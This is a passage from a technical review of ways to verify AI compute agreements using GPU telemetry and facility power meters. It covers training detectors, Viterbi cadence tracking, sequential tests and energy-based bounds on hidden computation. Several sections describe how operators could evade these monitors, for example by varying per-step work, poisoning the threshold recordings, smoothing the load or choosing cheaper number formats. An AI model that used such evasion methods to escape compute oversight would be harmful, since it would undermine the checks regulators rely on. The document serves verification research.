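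Combining windows can also help catch disguised training. If 42.6% of a chip's windows raise an alarm over a whole day, the chip stands out clearly from honest chips, where about 3% do. But Rahman and Tajdari's 42.6% is an average over three versions of the disguise. The detector may catch each version some of the time, or it may nearly always catch one and miss the others. In the second case, watching for longer would not reveal the versions it misses.

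The verifier can raise the detector's threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector will then miss more training. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Rahman and Tajdari's held-out results are detection rates for training only, and the study does not give a matching false-alarm rate for each detector.

### Learning from one kind of work

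Both of these detectors need examples of training and of permitted work. One-class verification uses examples of only one kind, either training or permitted work, and measures how far a new recording departs from them. The choice of examples determines which mistakes the verifier will make.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, describes a verifier trained only on power readings taken while Llama models were being trained. It placed the training of Qwen, another family of language models, close to these examples, and placed inference and the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier, further away. BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words, fell near the boundary. All the recordings came from a single GPU.

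This approach should handle unfamiliar permitted work well, because it passes anything that does not resemble its examples of ordinary training. It should also be easy to evade, because an operator only has to make training look different from those examples. It seems better suited to confirming that a declared run is what the operator claims than to finding a hidden one.

Kimpson took the opposite approach, with a monitor that learned only from permitted work and flagged anything else. He used an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the recordings at random. An unusual recording ends up alone after only a few splits, which gives it a high score. He recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200, with idling, prefill and decode as the permitted work, and set the alarm threshold using recordings from a different day.

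Once a second, the monitor checked the latest five-second window of current, and it raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows were suspicious. On a day of recordings kept for testing, it detected all 188 episodes of training that alternated with inference, although 47 began while an earlier alarm was still active. The median delay was three seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work.

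Most of those hours were idle. The monitor raised no false alarms during decode, but the test included only 0.475 hours of it. If false alarms occur at random at a rate of F an hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−FT). Setting this to 5% gives F ≈ 3/T, so the data are consistent with as many as 6.3 false alarms an hour. The test day included no permitted prefill.

The monitor also depends on a complete list of permitted work. When Kimpson left prefill out of the recordings, the monitor flagged every prefill window. The verifier would notice that mistake quickly. In another test, he trained the monitor on decode alone but set the threshold with both decode and idle recordings. Because the monitor had not been trained on idle recordings, they pushed the threshold above the scores of hidden training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so nothing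 would alert the verifier to the mistake.

A verifier can check for a faulty monitor by running a known training job. The working monitor flagged every window of ordinary training, while the faulty one flagged 0.17%. But an operator could defeat this check by training while the verifier makes the recordings used to set the monitor's threshold. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used for the threshold was enough to hide training under the disguise closest to permitted work, yet the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training. The test job therefore has to resemble the disguised training the verifier wants to detect.

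Recordings also go out of date. In a small check, a monitor using recordings from four minutes of decode flagged 29% of decode on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. Spreading the recordings over several days largely solved the problem for the one small model Kimpson tested, which had 168 million weights. A cloud company that serves hundreds of models would have to make far more recordings and repeat them after each software update.

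An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip is doing something the operator did not declare. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time during undeclared scientific work, when an ordinary classifier raised no alarm. This suits a verifier checking a data centre that has promised to serve a few named models, but it would be close to useless at a cloud provider whose customers run whatever they like.

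### Estimating the number of operations

A rule with a threshold of 10^26 operations also needs a count, which a verifier can try to estimate from energy use. In its simplest form, the estimate is

operations ≈ (E − P₀t) / c,

where E is the energy the chips use above their idle level, t is the length of the job, P₀ is the power that goes on overheads, and c is the energy per operation. The verifier finds P₀ and c by running training jobs of known size on the same hardware.

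One researcher tried this on two small machines. On a Jetson Orin Nano, an estimator that used power and memory activity had an average error of 4.5% across 21 training configurations. On a pair of V100s, data-centre chips from 2017, the median error across 88 configurations was 12.9% with power alone. Adding memory activity and traffic between the chips raised it to 15.1%, which suggests the extra signals added more noise than information. A small neural network reduced the error to 10.4%.

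The researcher then designed training jobs to mislead the estimator. The strongest method raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the job looked 41% smaller than it was. At that error, a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations would appear to be about 0.94 × 10^26 and fall under the threshold. The neural network version of the estimator was the most accurate on ordinary jobs but also the easiest to mislead. The same person designed both the estimator and the attempts to fool it, so a determined operator might find ways to mislead it more.

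The software also treated short pauses as the end of a job, so it counted one run as four smaller ones. A verifier could avoid this by adding up everything a chip does over several months, but the total would then include inference. The verifier would still need a detector to separate training from inference, and the count would leave out any training the detector missed.

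## Detecting training from a single facility power meter

A verifier that cannot monitor every chip could install its own single power meter on the supply to a hall or a whole site. Most of the detail that chip-level detectors use is lost in the total power, but the regular rise and fall in power from synchronized training can still be detectable. Kimpson and colleagues published a detector for this pattern in October 2026.

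### Why training has a rhythm at the meter

During a training step, thousands of chips do heavy arithmetic at the same time, then draw less power while they exchange gradients. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes large power swings of this kind in jobs on tens of thousands of chips.

The swings add up because the chips run and pause in step, whereas unrelated fluctuations would partly cancel. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the swing of one H100 at 667 watts, measured at the grid connection, if the chip falls to its idle level in each pause. At that rate, 100,000 chips in step would swing by about 67 megawatts.

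The equipment between the chips and the meter should not blur a rhythm this slow. Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, reports that a chip can change its power within microseconds, but its power supply slows changes at the facility level to roughly 50 milliseconds, a twentieth of a one-second training step. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, found that chips in a synchronous run reach their power peaks some milliseconds apart, also a short time compared with a step.

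Power use during inference also fluctuates, but without a common rhythm. A server generating text adds and removes requests at every step, so the work per step keeps changing. The chips serving one copy of a model work together, but separate copies aren't synchronized, so the fluctuations in their total power spread over a wide range of frequencies.

Training steps vary a little in length, and their average length also changes for longer periods, because no step can finish until the slowest chip does. Kimpson and colleagues cite measurements in which overheated chips, busy processors and congested network links slowed a run by tens of percent, for anything from tens of seconds to hours. If a run that repeats its step once a second slows by 20%, its frequency drops from 1 Hz to 0.8 Hz. Ordinary temperature changes over a day have a much smaller effect, about 1–2%.

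### Following a line that moves

A spectrum shows how strongly a signal fluctuates at each frequency. A steady rhythm appears as a narrow peak, called a line, which smears out if the rhythm's frequency drifts. Kimpson and colleagues therefore cut each five-minute recording into short pieces and follow the line from one piece to the next. The method comes from passive sonar, and astronomers also use it to search for gravitational waves.

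The software first subtracts the average power and divides the recording into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half. It calculates a spectrum for each frame and keeps the part between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 Hz apart, so this range contains 23 possible frequencies.

Next, the software compares the strength at each frequency with the median of its own frame:

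L(k, j) = ln S(k, j) − ln S̃(j)

Here S(k, j) is the strength at frequency k in frame j, and S̃(j) is the median strength over all 23 frequencies in that frame. If the whole site becomes busier, S and S̃ rise together and L stays the same.

The last step is a Viterbi search, which finds the best path through the frames when each frame allows one frequency. The path earns L at every frequency it passes through and pays a penalty λ for each notch it moves up or down between frames. Its score, averaged over the number of frames N, is

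V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ],

where the maximum is over all possible paths and λ is 1.

A grid of three frequencies and three frames shows how this works. Each cell below gives an invented strength, followed by L.

| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0000 Hz | 1 (−0.7) | 1 (−1.1) | 40 (2.3) |
| 0.9375 Hz | 2 (0) | 30 (2.3) | 4 (0) |
| 0.8750 Hz | 20 (2.3) | 3 (0) | 1 (−1.4) |

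In frame 1 the median is 2, so a strength of 20 is ten times the median and L is ln 10, or 2.3. The strongest cell moves up one frequency per frame. A path that follows it scores 2.3 in each of the three frames, minus a total penalty of 2 for its two moves, so V = (6.9 − 2)/3 ≈ 1.6. Among paths that stay at one frequency, the highest V is 0.8, at 0.9375 Hz.

The search keeps only the best path to each cell, so it doesn't have to try all 27 paths. A path can reach the middle cell of frame 2 from below with 2.3 − 1 = 1.3 points, from the same frequency with 0, or from above with −0.7 − 1 = −1.7. The search keeps the 1.3 and adds the cell's own 2.3, for a total of 3.6. Moving from there to the top cell of frame 3 gives 3.6 − 1 + 2.3 = 4.9, the highest total. On the full grid, this method avoids comparing about 10^49 paths.

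Random fluctuations rarely score well because their strongest frequency jumps around. A jump of ten notches subtracts ten points, far more than one strong cell is likely to add. But the search returns a best path for any recording, so the verifier needs a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues generated 200 recordings without a large training run and set the threshold so that at most two of them exceeded it, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. In one example, the threshold was about 0.91 and a recording of inference scored 0.73.

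### Results without disguise

All of these recordings were simulated. In each, one large job used 90% of the AI power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs shared the rest. The large job was training in half of the recordings and inference in the other half, so the detector had to detect a dominant line among several weak ones.

The tracker detected every large run when the cadence's typical drift was 0.4 Hz or less, 99% of them at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. An idealised test given the average spectrum of both kinds of recording detected them all, so a better detector could gain at most four percentage points over the tracker.

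A simpler test, which looks for one sharp peak in the spectrum of the whole recording, detected 98% of runs with no drift, but only 59% with a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% with a drift of 0.4 Hz. Another standard test, which needs the rhythm to stay exactly in time for five minutes, never detected more than 3%. The daily temperature effect would shift a 1 Hz cadence by at most 0.02 Hz, so the simple peak test might work well on a healthy run. Tracking matters when hardware degrades or an operator deliberately varies the rhythm.

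The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it depends on only the two or three highest scores among 200 recordings. The true rate for the chosen threshold could be as high as about 3.6%.

### The slowest meter that works

The meter has to meet three conditions, the first of which is that it takes readings often enough. If it takes r readings a second, a rhythm with a frequency f between r/2 and r appears at the false frequency r − f. At two readings a second, a cadence of 1.3 Hz appears at 0.7 Hz, still inside the range the tracker searches. At one reading a second, a cadence of 0.9 Hz appears at 0.1 Hz, outside the range. In the simulation, the detection rate stayed close to 100% at two readings a second and fell to 33% at one.

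A sharp anti-alias filter prevents these false frequencies by removing everything above r/2, but it raises the minimum to 2 × 1.7 = 3.4 readings a second.

The second condition concerns averaging. Many meters report the mean power over a short window. A window of τ seconds multiplies the size of a swing at frequency f by

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|.

Averaging over τ = 1 second removes a 1 Hz swing entirely, because each window contains one whole cycle and its high and low parts cancel. With τ = 0.5 seconds, a 1 Hz swing keeps 64% of its size and a 1.5 Hz swing keeps 30%. The lowest frequency removed entirely is 1/τ, which lies above the searched range only if τ is shorter than about 0.59 seconds. The tracker detected 94% of runs with half-second averaging and 32% with one-second averaging.

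The third condition is that the electrical equipment does not suppress a narrow band of frequencies (a notch) at the cadence. A notch that removed half of the swing lowered the detection rate by at most two percentage points. A notch centred between 1.0 and 1.2 Hz that removed 90% or more of the swing lowered the rate to 45–63%.

Some existing meters fail these conditions and others easily meet them. The power supplies in Meta's racks average their readings over one second, and the monitoring system records a value every few seconds, so its data would not show a one-second cadence. A verifier could buy a fast enough meter today. According to Cheerla, the synchrophasor units that utilities use to monitor the grid report 30 or 60 times a second.

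### How well the simulation matches real sites

The training half of the simulation comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which studied whether AI training could disturb the grid. Ko and Zhu had no measurements from the newest data centres, so they relied on published studies of chips and servers. They assumed that training steps repeat at 0.5–1.5 Hz, with heavy computation for 55–80% of each step and a 30% drop in power for the rest. Kimpson and colleagues added the slow drift.

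Public measurements from 2025 and 2026 support the basic idea. The utility Dominion Energy noticed power swings from a data-centre substation after a nearby line failed. According to Vanfretti (2026), the swings at first resembled a grid stability problem, until a longer record showed that the load itself was cycling. Cheerla reports a frequency of about 0.40 Hz and a record lasting a year. A regular cycle within the tracker's range can therefore reach a utility's instruments and persist, but its frequency does not identify its cause. Kimpson and colleagues measured a rhythm of 0.31–0.45 Hz on a single A100 that came from the chip's own power management, though they expect such rhythms to shrink relative to the training signal when the power draw of many chips is added together.

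Other evidence suggests that many runs are slower than the simulation assumes. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion* reports measured power swings that repeat at intervals from one second to tens of seconds. The tracker does not search below 0.3 Hz, which excludes the cadence of any run with steps longer than about 3.3 seconds. Abrupt rises and falls in power also produce weaker lines at multiples of the cadence, so a run with five-second steps might still show up at 0.4 or 0.6 Hz, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test this. Longer frames would let the verifier search lower frequencies but would make a drifting line harder to follow.

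The swing may also shrink as software improves. Ardestani and colleagues attribute the oscillations at Meta to communication that does not overlap with computation. Developers have a commercial reason to overlap the two, because idle chips waste money. The power draw of a single A100, which has no other chips to wait for, showed a periodic variation of only a few watts out of about 370.

The inference half of the simulation has weaker support than the training half. Ko and Zhu left inference out, reasoning that it is intermittent and runs on separate, low-power equipment. Kimpson and colleagues built their own model from published descriptions of serving software and chose the size of each fluctuation themselves. They deliberately gave inference more power in the searched range than training, but they left out a regular rhythm, the one feature that would make the tracker mistake inference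 for training. The low false-alarm rate is partly a result of leaving it out.

Researchers could check the inference model against real traces. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) recorded training, fine-tuning and inference on H100s every 0.1 seconds and published the data. The recordings come from counters inside a research computer, where training and fine-tuning used up to 16 machines of four chips each. The researchers calculated whole-facility power with a model. Measurements from working sites remain rare. At a March session held by NASPI (2026), a forum for engineers who measure the grid, one participant called data-centre waveforms "very hard to come by". In October, *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), which presents new chip recordings, still described the available data as limited.

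### Eight kinds of disguise

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated an operator who knows the detector, its threshold and the meter's specifications. They tried eight kinds of disguise, one at a time, at 46 settings. Some made the timing of the training steps irregular or changed their cadence, others reduced the swing in power or filled in the pauses, and one mixed the run with other work. Seven of the eight hid a large share of runs from the fixed-frequency tests, but the tracker still caught at least 95% of runs at 43 of the 46 settings.

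Only strong variation in the amount of work per step hid most five-minute windows from detection. The first version hid 55% at its strongest setting, and a second hid 73% but made learning much less efficient. Adding up the evidence from all possible paths, instead of keeping only the best one, raised the detection rate from 45% to 61% for the first version and from 28% to 36% for the second. This suggests that a better search could recover only part of what the variation hides.

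The tracker's success against mixing is weaker evidence than it appears. When Kimpson and colleagues reduced the main run's share of the site's power, they gave the freed share to the small training and fine-tuning runs, which have their own cadences. The tracker may have detected those instead of the main run's. In a separate test, other detectors always caught a run that shared the meter equally with unrelated work. None of these tests shows how well the tracker would find a run that used, say, 5% of the power at a site otherwise busy with inference.

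### Adding up a day of evidence

A training run lasts days or months, so the verifier can combine evidence from many windows. It can't raise an alarm at the first suspicious window, because even an honest site would set off a few false alarms a day.

Kimpson and colleagues instead keep a running product. They compare each window's score V with those of 5,000 simulated windows that contain no large training run, and calculate

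p = (1 + number of those windows that scored at least V) / 5,001.

A score typical of an honest site gives a p near one half, and a very high score gives a p near zero. The verifier converts each p into a factor e = 1/(2√p), multiplies the factors, and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000.

At an honest site, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so 1/(2√p) averages exactly 1 and the product does not grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the product, which starts at 1, will ever reach 1,000 to one in 1,000. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 0.1% however long the verifier watches, provided the windows are independent.

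A window that outscores all 5,000 comparison windows has a factor of about 35, so two such windows in a row at the start of a run would trigger an alarm after ten minutes. A window just inside the top 1% has a factor of 5, and the least suspicious window has a factor of one half.

Against the first version of the disguise, the test caught 68% of runs within an hour, 95% within three hours and all 200 within six. Against the second, it caught 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, it raised three false alarms, which is consistent with its stated false-alarm rate.

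The other 13% of runs escape detection because the disguise works better on some runs than on others. The tracker caught some runs in most windows, but it caught those with cadences between about 0.9 and 1.3 Hz in only 1–7% of windows. If every window had an independent 27% chance of detection, there would soon be enough evidence to detect all the runs.

Detections this rare cannot keep the product growing. Although the average factor at an honest site is 1, most factors are smaller, and a typical sequence of ordinary windows shrinks the product by about 18% per window. To offset that, a run that otherwise looks ordinary must produce an extremely suspicious window (a factor of 35) about once in 19 windows, or a moderately suspicious one (a factor of 5) about once in nine. For 25 of the 26 runs that escaped detection, the product did not grow on average, so this test would not catch them even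 after months.

As with the chip-level detectors, false alarms at an honest site may not be independent. If they are related, multiplying their probabilities together would make a single misunderstanding look like overwhelming evidence.

### Honest loads with a rhythm

The tracker detects a regular power cycle, whatever causes it. Kimpson and colleagues therefore simulated five loads that do not train a model. One ran every part of a training step and then discarded the update. Another computed gradients without using them. The other three were an unrelated program with a similar cycle, an oscillating power controller, and inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. Three classifiers using the tracker's score and other features of the signal had separated ordinary training from ordinary inference perfectly, but they labelled at least 97% of the recordings of each of these five loads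 as training.

For some of these loads, the result follows from how Kimpson and colleagues made the recordings. They simulated the job that discards its updates with the unaltered training model, so no classifier could have told it apart from training. The same problem would arise on real hardware, because no power meter, however fast, can distinguish two jobs that draw identical power at every moment. An operator with something to hide has no reason to run such a decoy, but an honest operator may well run a periodic job.

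Large inference services could produce such periodic jobs. Some companies reserve a group of machines for processing prompts, and these machines repeat similar forward passes and data transfers when demand is constant. Evaluating a model on a long list of questions could have the same effect. Nobody has published a measurement of how often this happens at the scale of a hall. If it is common, the verifier's real false-alarm rate will depend much more on the site's customers than on the 1% in the simulation.

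Astronomers keep a catalogue of spectral lines produced by their own instruments and discard any candidate that matches one. A verifier could build a similar catalogue for each site, but would need access to the hardware, and an operator who knew the catalogue could hide training by moving its cadence to a listed frequency. It is safer to use an alarm as a reason to ask the operator which job caused the line.

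Sites that may do some training are harder still to monitor. A fine-tuning job below the legal threshold also has a cadence, and the tracker doesn't measure how much computation a run performs. Training that never synchronizes has no common step for the tracker to find, and Kimpson and colleagues exclude such runs from the method's scope. In their one related test, on a run whose timing drifted and slipped heavily, the three classifiers detected between 47% and 100% of the recordings.

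### Smoothing the load

Grid operators worry that the rhythm that helps a verifier could set off larger oscillations. Southern Company, an American utility, limits power swings at a data centre's grid connection to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, according to Cheerla. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion* estimates that 100,000 H100s running in step would produce a swing of about 25 megawatts at the cadence itself. Such a site would have to cut the swing by about 60% to meet Southern Company's limit. The remaining rhythm might still be detectable, because the score depends on how far a line stands out from the fluctuations around it, not on its size in megawatts.

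Energy storage could remove the rhythm altogether. With a one-second step, those 100,000 chips might run at full power for 0.8 seconds and draw 67 megawatts less for the remaining 0.2. To keep the site's power draw constant, a storage system would have to absorb about 53 megawatts during each pause and return 13 megawatts during the rest of the step. That is only about 3 kilowatt-hours per cycle, but the system would go through 8.6 million cycles in 100 days. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) says batteries are poorly suited to such fast, continuous cycling and proposes combining them with supercapacitors at the edge of the site. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) notes that supercapacitors wear very little even when they charge and discharge constantly.

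Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate an energy store that flattens the load completely. If the site had a single store at its edge, one extra meter, at the store or between it and the chips, would recover the cadence. But storage can also sit in each rack. *EasyRider* (2026) describes a power supply for individual racks that spreads changes lasting milliseconds over 30 seconds or more. Metering each rack in a cluster the size of Meta's, with about 83,000 chips at 36 per rack, would take around 2,300 extra meters.

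A second meter cannot help if the chips themselves draw steady power. NVIDIA has built smoothing into its GB200 chips, including a minimum power level and limits on how quickly power can change. Meta uses software that gives the chips extra work whenever their power would otherwise dip. Ardestani and colleagues report that the software removed all visible training pulses from the power draw of a region-scale cluster and slowed training by less than 3%. The extra work also uses electricity, and completely filling the pauses that Ko and Zhu assume would raise the chips' average power by about 6–16%.

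Filling in the pauses was also one of the eight simulated disguises, and the tracker caught it every time. That result is hard to compare with Meta's evidence, which is a plot of the cluster's power. If the plot came from the usual rack readings, their one-second averaging would hide a one-second cadence even without smoothing, and a faster recording might still show a faint regular swing. But the disguise was only simulated, while Meta's software runs on a real cluster, so finding out whether smoothing hides training requires a fast recording from a site where it is switched on. Until someone publishes one, a verifier that relies on a facility meter would have to require the operator to turn smoothing off for tests, which grid rules may not allow.

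## How much hidden computation a power reading cannot exclude

Smoothing the load can hide the power pattern of training, but the chips still use energy for every operation. A verifier could therefore still estimate the amount of computation from the total energy used. An estimate well above what the operator had declared would suggest hidden computation.

A power reading is hard to convert into an amount of computation because the operator influences how much energy each operation takes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) found "no simple way to deduce an AI chip's rate of computation", even with physical sensors. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a later paper by Baker and the team behind the facility-meter detector, derives the hidden-compute bound β, the most undeclared computation that a power reading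 cannot exclude. β is a fraction of what the machine could have done at full speed in the number format the operator declared.

### Why energy does not fix the number of operations

A chip's power draw P is roughly

P = rF + P₀,

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy that each operation adds, and P₀ is the overhead, such as leakage and cooling, which the chip draws even when it computes nothing. A chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second at 2 picojoules each (a picojoule, or pJ, is a trillionth of a joule) draws 200 watts on top of its overhead. So does a chip that performs 200 trillion at 1 pJ each. A meter cannot distinguish them.

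Most of r is the energy needed to switch circuits between zero and one. Kimpson and colleagues split it into four factors:

r ≈ κ × α × C × V².

Here κ depends on the number format, α on the values in the calculation, and C on how far the data travels. V is the supply voltage.

Arithmetic on shorter numbers needs fewer circuits, so it uses less energy. On an A100, measurements in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) work out to about 0.56 pJ per operation for 16-bit numbers and 1.4 pJ for the more precise TF32 format. Software can also use one format to produce the result of another. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) reports that a GB200 did about 40% more work per joule when it replaced large 32-bit multiplications with combinations of 16-bit ones. The chip drew more power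 this way but used less energy in total, because it finished in less than half the time.

A chip's power draw depends on the values it processes, because a circuit uses energy mainly when a bit changes. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites an experiment in which an A100 drew 67% more power when it multiplied random numbers than when it multiplied a fixed value. It also ran about 4% slower, so each operation used roughly 74% more energy. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) also proposes that random inputs increase power draw because they flip more bits from one clock cycle to the next.

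Fetching data from the chip's main memory takes about 100 times as much energy as fetching it from the small memories beside the arithmetic circuits. This matters little for large matrix multiplications, which reuse each number many times, but more for jobs that spend most of their time moving data.

A chip can run at a lower voltage when its clock is slower, which reduces the energy per operation. At a fixed voltage, doubling the clock speed doubles both the power and the number of operations per second, so the energy per operation stays the same. The user of a chip can often choose its clock speeds or cap its power, as *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) describes. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that voltage can change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5.

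### Two limits on hidden work

The derivation assumes that the operator cannot falsify the meter's readings and that the declared work ran in its declared format. The verifier cannot confirm the second assumption from power readings and must check it another way.

Energy sets the first limit on hidden work. Suppose the operator declares D operations. An honest run might use as much as r_high joules for each, plus the highest plausible overhead, so the verifier cannot object to any total below that. If the declared work actually used only r_low joules per operation and the overhead was at its lowest, the energy left over for hidden work would be

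(r_high − r_low) × D + ΔE₀,

where ΔE₀ is the difference between the highest and lowest overhead energy. Dividing this by r_hidden, the lowest energy cost of a hidden operation, gives the number of operations it could support. Let h be the declared work as a share of the machine's capacity. As a fraction of that capacity, the hidden work is then at most

sh + b, where s = (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden and b = ΔP₀ / (r_hidden × F_max).

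ΔP₀ is the range of the overhead in watts, and F_max is the chip's top speed in the declared format. This limit loosens as declared work grows, because uncertainty about the energy each declared operation uses applies to more operations.

Time also limits hidden work. Declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h for anything else. If the chip runs the hidden format γ times as fast as the declared one, the hidden work is at most γ(1 − h). This limit falls as h rises and reaches zero when declared work fills the whole period.

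The hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so the worst case for the verifier is where they meet. Setting sh + b equal to γ(1 − h) and solving gives

h* = (γ − b) / (s + γ) and β* = γ(s + b) / (s + γ).

### The bound on an A100

Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy of matrix multiplications on an A100 in 60 combinations of number format, values and memory use. Across all formats, the energy ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ per operation. Format alone changed it by a factor of 13.5, values by 1.88 and the location of the data by only 1.04. Within the 16-bit format they treated as declared, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation.

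To find the cost of hidden work, they added increasing amounts of 8-bit arithmetic to otherwise identical ten-second periods and measured how much the total energy rose. The cautious end of their estimate was 0.51 pJ per operation. The overhead varied by 41.2 watts, including an allowance for error in the readings. The A100's published top speed is 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit integers, so γ is 2. The other terms are

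s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) ≈ 0.26

β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16,

and the worst case occurs when declared work takes up 42% of the machine's capacity.

An A100 can perform 2.7 × 10^19 16-bit operations in a day. If the declared work uses 42% of that capacity, the verifier's uncertainty about its energy use is about 3.4 kilowatt-hours, and the overhead adds another 1.0. At 0.51 pJ per operation, those 4.4 kilowatt-hours are enough for 3.1 × 10^19 hidden operations, or 1.16 times the chip's daily 16-bit capacity. The hidden operations can exceed that capacity because they use a format that runs twice as fast, so the remaining 58% of the day is equivalent to 116% of a day of 16-bit work.

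The true worst case may be below this bound, because nobody has shown that one run can combine the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work. To find out how much of the bound an operator could use, Kimpson and colleagues built a test schedule that hid at least 0.41 of the machine's capacity without using more energy than an honest run. Declared work took 22% of capacity, so hidden operations outnumbered declared ones by almost two to one. The worst case on this hardware, for a meter combined with a check of the declared format, therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

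A site with 40,000 A100s has a capacity of about 1.1 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. If the same fractions applied to every chip, which is a large assumption, the site could hide between 4.4 × 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^26 operations. The upper figure is enough for an entire run above the 10^26 threshold.

### What would shrink the bound

The verifier can reduce β by learning more about the declared work or by making assumptions about the hidden work. Each main step in the table keeps all the conditions above it.

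| Added condition | β* | What an agreement would need |
|---|---|---|
| Declared format checked | 1.16 | Proof that the declared work ran, and in which format |
| Clock speed and memory use observed | No figure | Signed clock readings, locked clocks or a new outside sensor |
| Declared work re-executed | 0.34 | A trusted cluster with closely matched chips, and access to code and data |
| Hidden work resembles two measured language-model jobs | 0.071 | Grounds for assuming that hidden work costs at least as much energy |
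| Overhead is that of a chip already in use | 0.059 | Grounds for ruling out the overhead of a cold, unused chip |
| *Alternative:* hidden work uses 16-bit numbers | 0.66, or 0.23 with re-execution | Grounds for ruling out cheaper formats |

Re-execution reduces the bound because the verifier can measure how much energy the declared work uses instead of allowing for the whole range. Some uncertainty remains because the verifier's chips may not use exactly as much energy as the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a difference of 0.05 pJ per operation, somewhat more than the 2–3% they found among A100s. With a difference of 0.2 pJ, which they consider possible between chips from different makers, the bound would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

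The bound "tightens sharply" once the verifier can re-run declared work, as Kimpson writes in a later paper, but only if the verifier also knows the operator's clock speed. Otherwise the operator may have run the work at a different voltage from the verifier's test, and the bound stays at about 1, so re-running the work adds almost nothing beyond what checking the format does. Kimpson and colleagues know of no way to observe or fix the clock that a verifier could deploy today, so every figure from 0.34 down depends on technology that isn't ready.

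The step from 0.34 to 0.071 is the largest in proportion, and a verifier cannot achieve it through inspection. The 0.51 pJ figure comes from multiplying zeros, which does no useful work. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also measured part of Pythia-6.9B, a small language model, as it processed real text with 8-bit weights. In the configuration that used less energy, of the two they tested, each operation took at least 2.53 pJ, five times as much. They do not claim that all useful computation takes this much energy, so a verifier relying on 0.071 would be assuming that the operator cannot do useful computation with less energy per operation.

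The alternative assumption, that hidden training uses 16-bit numbers, is easier to defend for an A100. Kimpson and colleagues argue that nobody can pre-train a frontier model with 8-bit integers. But newer chips also support 8-bit floating-point numbers, which developers have used in training, so the assumption may not hold for those chips.

Uncertainty about overhead accounts for about 70% of the remaining bound of 0.059. A trusted sensor that measured the overhead directly would halve the bound to 0.030. Even with a bound of 0.059, the 40,000-chip site could hide about 6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, which is far below the 10^26 threshold but about 11 times what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

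### How re-execution would work

Re-execution resembles Shavit's check of training transcripts, except that the verifier would also measure the energy. Baker and colleagues suggest checking inference similarly, by repeating it on a random sample of prompts. Repeating even 1% of a 10^26-operation run would occupy 1,000 A100s at full speed for 37 days.

An honest rerun may not match the original exactly, because results depend on the type of chip and on small random differences in the order of its calculations. The verifier has to eliminate these differences or allow for them without accepting a false record. Baker and colleagues list many possible checks, such as requiring a random order for the training data, but say it is unclear which would be enough.

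Operators also have to declare the right amount of computation. An operator that overstated its declared work could pass off hidden work as part of it. Checks for duplicate records and unnecessary calculations would help, though Baker and colleagues expect the second check to be difficult. An honest operator could also declare too little by mistake. A developer who repeats the forward pass to save memory performs eight operations per weight for each token instead of six. If the developer declared only six, a quarter of the computation would look undeclared.

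The rerun also requires the operator's code, weights and data. Like Shavit, Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose rerunning the work at a site that both sides trust. They warn that, in some futures, governments might consider this information as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. The verifier adopted power monitoring to avoid handling such material, so adding a rerun gives up part of that advantage.

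A verifier can also count time instead of energy. Baker and colleagues propose adding up the hours for which chips were active and subtracting the hours that the declared work should have taken. If an A100 normally reaches 50% of its top speed, a declared job of 5.6 × 10^23 operations should take about a million chip-hours. An operator that reached 60% would need only about 830,000, leaving 170,000 for undeclared work. With this method, the verifier doesn't need to know the energy used per operation, but it does need to know how efficiently the operator can run its chips.

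### Is energy a constraint that evaders cannot escape?

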